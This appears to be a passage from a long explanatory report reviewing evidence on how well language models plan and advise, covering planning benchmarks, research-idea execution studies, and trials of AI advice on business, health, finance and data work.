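| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner in the comparison, had won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Gemini solved 68% of the problems and Scorpion Maidu 65%, but the gap varied by type of problem. In Spanner, where an agent collects spanners on its way to tighten some nuts, Gemini solved all 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu 30. In Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. Even so, these results refute the general claim that language models can't assemble a valid plan. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps.

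The models may have seen similar problems in training, because although the particular problems were new, the eight types were public. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that, even with scrambled names, it consistently recognised four of the types and never recognised the other four. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. On the four types it never recognised, Gemini solved 141 problems with ordinary names and 134 with scrambled ones, so recognition explains little of its success there. Scrambling the names lowered the scores of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 far more, which suggests that they relied more on what the words mean.

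The models also use much more computing power. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gibibytes (GiB) of memory and often finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A conventional planner will usually be the better choice for a company that already has its delivery problem written in PDDL.

Language models still need an outside checker because they can return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that failed VAL. Kambhampati's position still holds on this point, although the models now pass the check far more often.

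### What reasoning training added to text

GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems with scrambled names, and GPT-5, released a few months later, solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably comes from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. This would fit Kambhampati's division of planning into two jobs, knowing about actions and putting them in order. Text would supply much of the knowledge, and later training would supply most of the ability to order the actions. But the two models may also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show how much any one change contributed.

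*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can carry out a plan they are given, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models received a list of words with a number for each, were told which words to look up, and had to keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed to complete four steps in one reply, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100.

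R1 had received extra training, but it could also write out its working before answering, which helps by itself. A model that records the state after each step is doing roughly what a validator does, and is less likely to plan an impossible step, such as loading flour into a van that is still in Worksop. Reasoning training probably teaches a model to use such a record well. The companies publish little about this training, so Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess that o1 had used large amounts of artificial data to learn which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers. If they are right, part of the skill comes from exercises with checkable answers, and the model would not have learned it from reading alone.

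### When nobody supplies the file

All of these tests give the model a file that lists every object, relevant fact and possible action in the problem, and each action always has the stated effects. The woman in Bassetlaw has no such file. If someone wrote one for her but left out the 28-day registration rule, a validator would pass a plan to open in two weeks.

Travel planning is a step closer to real requests, because the planner has to find the facts and work out what the traveller needs. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial travel market with 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars, and 800 requests, of which 533 can be met and 267 can't. The models search the market with tools and submit an itinerary, which a program scores by fixed rules. The researchers made an itinerary with a perfect score for each solvable request, so a perfect score is known to be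 possible on all 533.

An itinerary counts as fully feasible only if it passes every applicable check. Among other things, all bookings must exist, the traveller must have time to get from one place to the next, and the total must stay within the budget. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, met this standard on 46.2% of the solvable trips. The next best, Kimi-K2.5, reached 17.1%, and the median was 6.6%. The researchers could not test Anthropic's Claude models, which were unavailable from their location.

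GPT-5.6 rarely invented a hotel or flight. Its main weakness was failing to meet needs that the traveller had implied but not stated. For example, a request might mention that the traveller is disabled without listing the facilities she requires. GPT-5.6 failed the check for these needs on 53.7% of the trips to which it applied, compared with 13.3% on the next most difficult check.

That result needs some care because the benchmark used a fixed table to decide which facilities each kind of traveller needs, and real people's needs vary more. The models also couldn't ask questions. A human travel agent would ask about wheelchair access, and a chatbot could too. The benchmark therefore shows how often a model can guess what people leave out, which matters most when someone asks once and follows the answer. It is weaker evidence of how well a model would plan over a longer conversation.

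The main difficulty in another benchmark, *WorldTravel* (2026), is the timetable. It contains 150 trips to five European cities, with an average of more than 15 linked constraints per trip. For instance, a late museum entry can rule out the only available lunch booking and then the train. GPT-5.2 produced a feasible schedule for 32.7% of the trips when given the information as text, and for 19.3% when it had to read it from images of web pages. People scored 77.9% on a sample of 30 trips. Performance fell as the number of constraints grew, with a marked drop at about ten. The designers deliberately blocked time slots, often until only one schedule was possible, so most holidays should be easier to plan.

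### Goals that no plan can reach

Sometimes the most useful advice is that a goal is impossible. In the 2024 tests, Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 Blocksworld problems so that no plan could solve them. The preview version of o1 identified 27% of them as unsolvable. For 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the remaining 54% it wrote a full plan that could not work.

GPT-5.6 did much better on the impossible trips in TREK, refusing and giving the right reason for 97% of them. But many of these trips are impossible for reasons a search can reveal, such as a hotel that doesn't exist or two cities without a direct flight. An impossible goal is harder to recognize when each step looks possible and only the combination fails.

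Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found evidence that this takes a separate ability. They gave models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some were about a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what will be true after one of them. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any sequence of actions could lead to a given situation.

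The researchers then looked for the simplest statistical model that explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best one had two abilities, whose contributions multiply:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, great strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. The first ability, judging single steps, improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The second, judging what is reachable, hardly improved, and it also stayed flat when the models could keep files of the situations they had explored and the dead ends they had found.

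The largest model in this study had 27 billion parameters, making it much smaller than today's leading systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that larger models may have overcome some of this weakness, but finding a plan when one exists is a different skill from recognising that no plan will work. For the food stall, the second skill would mean noticing that no menu or opening hours could bring in enough customers on that street.

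### Twenty steps that all have to work

A plan with many steps can fail even if each step is very likely to be right. If every step has probability p of being correct, and errors are independent of one another, then a plan with n steps is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% each:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore make a large difference to long plans. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the chance of a faultless result falls to a given level s at a length of ln(s) / ln(p). The last column below uses s = 0.5.

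| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Length at which the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

Real errors are not independent, so this calculation does not show that long plans from language models are bound to fail, as people often use it to argue. If each step in a set of 20-step plans is right 95% of the time, the share of flawless plans can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of plans, perhaps because the model has confused two towns with the same name. It is 0% if every plan contains exactly one error, with the errors spread evenly across the 20 steps.

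Sinha and colleagues found that errors can also cause further errors. In their running-total task, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs had no mistakes after 15 steps. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes later. Earlier errors did not have this effect on reasoning models. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one reply, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. Looking up numbers and adding them is much easier than the steps of most real projects, but the result shows that a long chain of steps does not by itself make a model fail.

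The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors. Suppose the user fixes four out of five errors as she goes. A step with a 5% chance of being wrong then has a 1% chance of staying wrong, and the chance that all 20 steps work rises from 36% to 82%. How many errors people catch depends on what they know and on when the error shows. The van driver in Worksop will go to Retford first without being told, and may never notice that the plan left this out. The woman who buys a trailer and then finds she has nowhere to keep it overnight will notice the error only after she has spent the money.

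## Do plans that experts rate highly work when carried out?

Most plans can't be checked by a validator, so people ask someone experienced to read them. Research proposals are a good test of how far to trust that person's judgment, because they set out steps towards a goal, experts often rate them, and in one case 43 researchers went on to carry them out.

### Ideas that reviewers preferred

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine researchers each proposed one new way of prompting language models, on topics such as reducing bias or improving answers in mathematics. Each received $300, and the five whose ideas scored best received another $1,000.

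The competing ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each topic, the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas, and removed near-duplicates, which left only about 5% of them. It compared the remaining ideas in pairs to find the best ones. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide their source. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right half the time, no better than chance.

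Seventy-nine researchers reviewed proposals from a language model and from humans. They rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to show whether the difference in feasibility was real.

### A hundred hours on each idea

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by recruiting 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or the model had written it. The random assignment prevented researchers from choosing the more promising ideas. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as which data to use, but not the proposed method.

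Then 58 reviewers judged the papers and the code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. Four or five reviewers read each project. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out.

| Score | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
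| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers scored effectiveness before the work by guessing whether the method would beat existing ones, and afterwards by judging the measured results. On the later scale, 5 means mixed results with small gains, so the average idea from either source did not clearly work. The overall scores were also well below 6, the level at which a major conference might barely accept a paper.

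The model's ideas lost 1.88 points for effectiveness, while the human ideas lost 0.05. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The model's ideas also lost significantly more on the other three scores.

It is much less certain that the human ideas were better after execution. Their lead in effectiveness is significant if every review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent, because they all depend on how that one project turned out. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the final difference was not significant on any score (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). They had preregistered the hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution, and they say their evidence is too weak to confirm it.

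The early ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.17 for the model's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For excitement, the correlation among the model's ideas was −0.32, so the ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement ratings than the others once carried out. These figures are rough. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is consistent with true values from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early ratings may help predict success, but probably not much.

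### Why the scores fell

There is little sign that the researchers who carried out the projects made the model's ideas worse. They made an average of 3.1 changes to each of the model's ideas and 2.9 to each human one, and reviewers found the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. Some changes exposed faults that readers had missed. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others called for recruiting people to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one of these, a planned study with native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the high excitement score. However, the gap was just as large when Si and colleagues excluded all six.

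They put more weight on a change in what the reviewers looked at. People who read a proposal often assumed that the experiments would go well. One wrote about a model's idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once there were results, almost all reviewers discussed them. Reviewers also noticed weak comparisons with earlier methods, missing analyses and heavy computing requirements, which they had mostly overlooked before.

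This explains why scores would fall in general, but the human ideas went through the same two rounds of review and kept most of their scores. Perhaps the model's proposals owed more of their appeal than the human ones to promises that nobody had thought through. Si and colleagues did find that people were better than the model at planning experiments feasible in three months, although they had told both to do so.

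Some of the fall might also be a statistical effect called regression to the mean. A review score reflects the quality of an idea but also luck, such as a generous reviewer. Someone who picks the ideas with the highest scores will tend to pick lucky ones, and the luck won't repeat. If r is the correlation between the first and second scores, and the two rounds have the same average and spread, then:

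expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

For example, if the average score is 5 and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.5, ideas that first scored 7 will average 6 the second time, even though the ideas haven't changed.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of the Stanford result, because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random rather than picking those with high scores. The model's ideas could still have been lucky as a group in the first round, but chance would produce a lead as large as theirs in expected effectiveness only about once in a thousand times. They started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.66 points behind, so they fell 1.83 points more. If the early lead had been pure luck, regression would account for 1.17 of those points. The other 0.66 is the final difference, which is not significant. The safest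 conclusion is therefore that the model's early lead disappeared.

The system also selected ideas before any person read them, picking the best from about 200 per topic. Si and colleagues had chosen its ranking method because it was good at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, so it favoured ideas that would appeal to reviewers, whether or not they would work. If this contributed to the fall, anyone who asks a model for many plans and keeps the most impressive one should expect a similar fall when that plan is carried out.

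Using a model as the judge may not help. *HindSight* (2026) compares generated ideas with papers that researchers published later, and the ideas that a model rated as most novel matched later work less often. A truly original idea might match nothing, however, so this measure favours conventional ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind test of 26 pairs, each consisting of the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge given only the text preferred the untested rewrite in ten of the 26 pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. These results also matter for dangerous projects, since experts often have to grade plans that nobody is allowed to carry out.

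### What newer models do with an open question

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford study with people carrying out a newer model's ideas. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), proposals from more recent models still trailed human papers by 11 points in overall rating. Proposals without a counterpart in human research did worst on execution, trailing by 15 points. But reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have affected their ratings.

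Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had an agent carry out entire research projects. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so that the agent could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days for each question, later extended to six. It also had $3,000 for its own running costs and rented processors for experiments. Its task was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results.

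Reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, so the engineering was not the problem. Kirgis and colleagues intervened only a few times, for example to fix a software bug and to ask for clearer writing.

The agents' initial plans were reasonable too, and the reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ones. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests and never started over. In the personas project, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also had a separate copy of the model review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing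 their claims. Both agents finished having spent less than half of their $3,000.

This fits the suspicion from the taxi experiments that text-trained models cope better while a project goes to plan than after a setback. But two projects are not enough to confirm it, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or got stuck on an early conclusion. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

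### Proposals that people test and revise

Models have done better when someone tests many proposals and reports the results back to them. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a cloning reaction, a routine way of copying DNA. GPT-5 suggested changes, scientists tested them, and the model received the best results before suggesting more. Nobody gave it scientific advice. The final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA, and repeated experiments confirmed the gain.

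Most of that gain came from a step for which GPT-5 made 13 suggestions at once, without revising them. The best of these improved the result by a factor of 36. Another step, which GPT-5 worked on over five rounds with 44 variants in total, improved by a factor of 2.6. The scientists had to test dozens of GPT-5's suggestions, so the study is good evidence that some were excellent but weaker evidence that any single one would have worked.

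The retests also showed regression to the mean. The scientists had measured each variant only once, and when they repeated the eight best from the five rounds, many had smaller effects than before. One kept its original performance and became part of the final version. OpenAI compared the result with the standard procedure, not with what scientists could have found in the same number of attempts, so the study does not measure uplift.

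*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with 24 human experts at designing experiments to solve eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model on. A separate coding agent ran every experiment and reported a score, so only the choice of experiments differed. Models and experts had the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, which on average needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score, though this margin is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts could not use AI to design their experiments.

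This looks like the opposite of what Kirgis and colleagues found. Opus 5.5 is a newer model than the one they used, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Each experiment gave the model a number that showed whether it was getting closer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such number and had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

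Models can also do the testing when the work is all on a computer. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for training language models and wrote the code to try them. Many of the ideas ran successfully, and the best of each model's 50 beat the starting method. As in the cloning study, the best of 50 is weak evidence of how well a typical idea works. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that models trained on the results of such tests can propose less varied ideas.

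### Can a model pick the winner in advance?

Testing an idea can take a hundred hours, so it would be very useful to know beforehand which ones will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from AI papers had done better in experiments. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the pairs. After further training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right on 77%.

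Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. Random guessing, done separately for each order, would score only about 25% under this rule, so GPT-4.1 may have predicted results a little better than the comparison suggests.

The trained system also did better than human experts on a smaller set of 45 pairs, picking the winner in 29, compared with 22 for a majority vote among five experts. The experts often favored ideas that involved complicated mathematics but did not work.

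The hardest test used unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford project. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat the established method, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so this result is only suggestive. If most of the new ideas failed, always predicting failure would also be right more than half the time.

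*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found a similar benefit from training. Given pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods, a small trained model picked the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Both studies suggest that models can learn to predict success from written records of attempts and their results. AI research has unusually many such records because researchers publish scores on shared tests. Few other fields have similar records, and there are probably none for new food stalls.

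Predictions are less reliable in laboratory science. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the full set-up of real experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and asked them to rank the options by their results. For example, a model might rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each yielded. The models could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours, but the rules barred them from looking up the results. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. The best model averaged 0.478 on the 100 public tasks. The researchers chose most of these tasks partly for their difficulty, so the score may understate what models can do on ordinary experiments. More computing did not help, and GPT-6 Astra did no better when it took almost five times as long.

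The models' rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). A second model asked to check the first model's plan may therefore agree because both make the same assumption.

In *SciPredict* (2026), a test with 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, human experts were much better than models at knowing when to trust their own predictions. The experts were right about 80% of the time when they thought an outcome could be predicted without doing the experiment, but only about 5% of the time when they thought it couldn't. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. An expert who reads a plan may therefore be most useful if she says which parts she can't judge until someone has tried them.

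## Do people who follow a model's advice get better results?

The researchers in the Stanford project had to carry out the idea they received. People who ask a model for advice usually get several suggestions and can ignore any of them, so their results also depend on what they ask and how they use the reply. Trials in business, health and office work have measured these results, and a study of personal finance simulated what would happen if people followed a model's advice exactly.

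### Business advice by WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. Owners were randomly assigned either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guide, since only one of the 640 owners mentioned it when describing recent changes to their business.

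The researchers had given the assistant background on small Kenyan businesses so that it would suggest, for example, raising money from family or a savings group rather than from venture capitalists. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to read more about one of them. Over the following two months, the owners reported their revenue and profits four times.

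| Owners | Effect of the assistant on revenue and profits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker businesses before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger businesses before the trial | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the businesses differed from one another. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference, but the researchers had also planned to compare businesses that started above the median with those that started below it. The version published in Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss because its confidence interval includes zero. Regression to the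 mean can't explain the difference between the groups, since it would affect businesses with and without the assistant equally.

This was unexpected because AI had helped the weakest workers most in earlier experiments on tasks such as writing and customer support. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems, but their later analysis of the messages did not support this. Both groups asked about much the same topics, and a program trained to tell their questions apart was right only 49% of the time. The advice they received was also similar, averaging 22 suggestions per weaker owner and 26 per stronger one. In the published paper, they attribute the difference in results to which suggestions the owners chose to carry out.

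According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, every owner received both generic suggestions, such as lowering prices or advertising, and more specific ones. The weaker owners were more likely to act on the generic ones. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their business. One began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another got advice on keeping the power on during blackouts.

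In one exchange, the owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus asked how to get ahead of the many similar stalls nearby. The assistant suggested special dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness. When the owner typed "3" to choose the loyalty scheme, the assistant listed five ways to run one, including birthday treats and discounts for bringing a friend. None of this is wrong, but it is generic advice that would fit almost any food business. The assistant did not ask whether the customers were regulars or passengers passing through, which would largely decide whether a loyalty scheme was worthwhile.

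Discounts are also riskier than they sound. Suppose the woman in Bassetlaw sells 45 flatbreads a day at £7.50, and each costs £4.50 to make, so she earns £3 on each. If she takes 10% off the price, she earns only £2.25 on each and has to sell 60 a day to make the same profit.

Even so, discounts and advertising probably don't explain the whole loss. If the extra 12 in every 100 weaker owners who used them had caused the group's fall of nearly 10%, each would have had to lose about 80% of their income. Perhaps other owners cut prices more deeply than they otherwise would have, or something else went wrong. Otis and colleagues could only search the owners' short descriptions for certain words, and they did not randomly assign owners to follow particular suggestions. The trial is therefore good evidence that the advice affected weaker and stronger businesses differently, but it gives less support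 for any explanation of the difference.

If the gain for stronger businesses is real, it is about as large as the gain from good human-led training. The assistant cost a few dollars per owner, while training programmes often cost hundreds. But the trial lasted only two months and tested a model from 2023.

### Where the diagnosis got lost

Business advice is hard to grade because nobody knows the best plan for a particular business. Some medical questions have agreed answers, so researchers can check whether the model gave the right advice and whether the user took it up.

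Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations that might arise at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the possible diagnoses. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

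The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
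|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Fewer than 34.5% of the people who used a model named a relevant condition in their final answers. People without a model did significantly better, so the models had negative uplift on this task. The odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high without a model, which would raise a 33% success rate to about 46%.

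The models had no detectable effect on participants' choice of response, which matters more to a patient. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time with or without a model, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models were also weaker at this task, averaging 56.3% correct when given the full scenario.

The first loss occurred when people described the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models' scores on the full scenarios therefore seem less relevant to ordinary use, because doctors had written the descriptions, while a real patient has to decide whether a symptom such as a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

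The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK.

Much of the remaining loss came after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

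More medical knowledge in the models would hardly have helped users. If the models had been right every time they were given the full scenario, and nothing else had changed, the share of users who named a relevant condition would have risen from at most 34.5% to about 36%. Medical training for users doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

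The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms or making the most likely answer stand out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. In their study, test scores poorly predicted users' results. In several cases a model got over 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Simulated patients, played by another language model, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

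The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the written scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to keep asking. They may also be frightened and in pain, which could make the conversation worse.

### A lifetime of doing as the model says

People in both trials could ignore good advice. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates people who follow a model's advice every year from age 22 to 89.

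For the study, 1,000 American adults wrote to a model about their finances and asked for advice on spending and investing. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. Each year, the simulation gave every simulated person a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit the simulated person. GPT-5.2 replied in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the reply into exact amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay rises, job losses and investment returns at random, and repeated the process for the next year.

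In the worked example, a 26-year-old earns $62,223 a year after tax and wants to go out more without sacrificing his savings. GPT-5.2 advised him to keep an emergency fund, invest 15–25% of his income and move $300–$600 a month into an account for fun. The smaller model turned this into $12,445 for shares and $5,400 for bonds. The $5,400 equals twelve months of fun money at $450, the middle of the range, so the smaller model seems to have counted money for going out as savings, which raised his savings rate from 20% to 29% of his after-tax income. One example can't show how common such mistakes are, but it shows that even the simulation had to interpret the advice.

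Most of the advice was sound by the standards of economic theory. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many real people of all ages reported having little. The simulated people held diversified funds and very few individual stocks or cryptocurrencies, and they reduced the proportion of their money in the stock market after about age 45. GPT-5.2's replies also covered topics that people had not asked about. For example, 84% of replies mentioned keeping money readily available, compared with 6% of requests.

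GPT-5.2 was less good at adjusting the advice to a person's circumstances. Choukhmane and colleagues found that its recommendations clustered at round numbers and that it gave retirees fixed rules for withdrawing money. The best-known such rule is to spend 4% of one's savings in the first year of retirement and then increase the amount only with inflation. These rules don't adjust for a person's health or for market returns after retirement. Simulated retirees who followed the advice spent too little of their savings. GPT-5.2 may well have learned these rules of thumb from books and websites about money, which are full of them, but Choukhmane and colleagues didn't trace their source.

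The advice also worked badly when people lost their jobs. In theory, someone with savings should spread a temporary loss of income over many years. If she loses $30,000 and has 30 years ahead of her, she could spend about $1,000 a year less (ignoring interest) and hardly notice. The simulated people had built emergency funds on the model's advice, but when they lost their jobs they drew on them too little and cut their spending sharply, even when they had enough in the bank.

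The requests caused part of the problem. When the researchers replaced them with a detailed description of the person's finances and asked for professional advice based on economic theory, the replies relied less on simple rules and spread spending more evenly. According to Stanford's business school, people who knew little about finance gave the model less information and got more generic advice, which left their simulated counterparts nearly $50,000 poorer by age 60. The model was partly responsible for other differences. It recommended more shares to men than to women, and about a third of that gap remained when the requests differed only in a sentence stating the writer's gender.

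These results measure the effect of acting on advice, but people often receive advice without acting on it. The results also don't measure uplift, because the study compares simulated people who always obey with real people who may have heard the same advice many times. A simulated person who followed a leaflet's advice to save a fifth of her income and buy an index fund would probably also end up richer than the average respondent. The study can show whether the advice is worth following, but we would need a trial to find out what people do with it.

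The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. However, Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge that they collected single requests rather than conversations. In a conversation, a person who has just lost her job could reply that she has six months' pay in the bank and ask whether she needs to cancel everything.

### Better work, but no lasting skill

Models can help people do better work on some tasks. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this with employees of the consulting firm BCG, most of whom had no coding experience. The abstract lists 573 consultants, while the main text lists 986 participants, 487 of whom submitted work.

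The researchers used three tasks that would normally go to a data scientist: writing code, understanding statistics and making predictions from data. Each consultant did two of the tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One group received ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and a short lesson in using it. The other received a lesson in using resources such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. BCG's data scientists and a research team at OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but couldn't solve them alone.

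The consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale based on the work of data scientists who did not use AI. Those with ChatGPT who already knew some coding matched the data scientists on coding and statistics. This is a large improvement over a realistic alternative, but the scores cover only people who submitted work, so the comparison could be misleading if different kinds of people gave up in each group.

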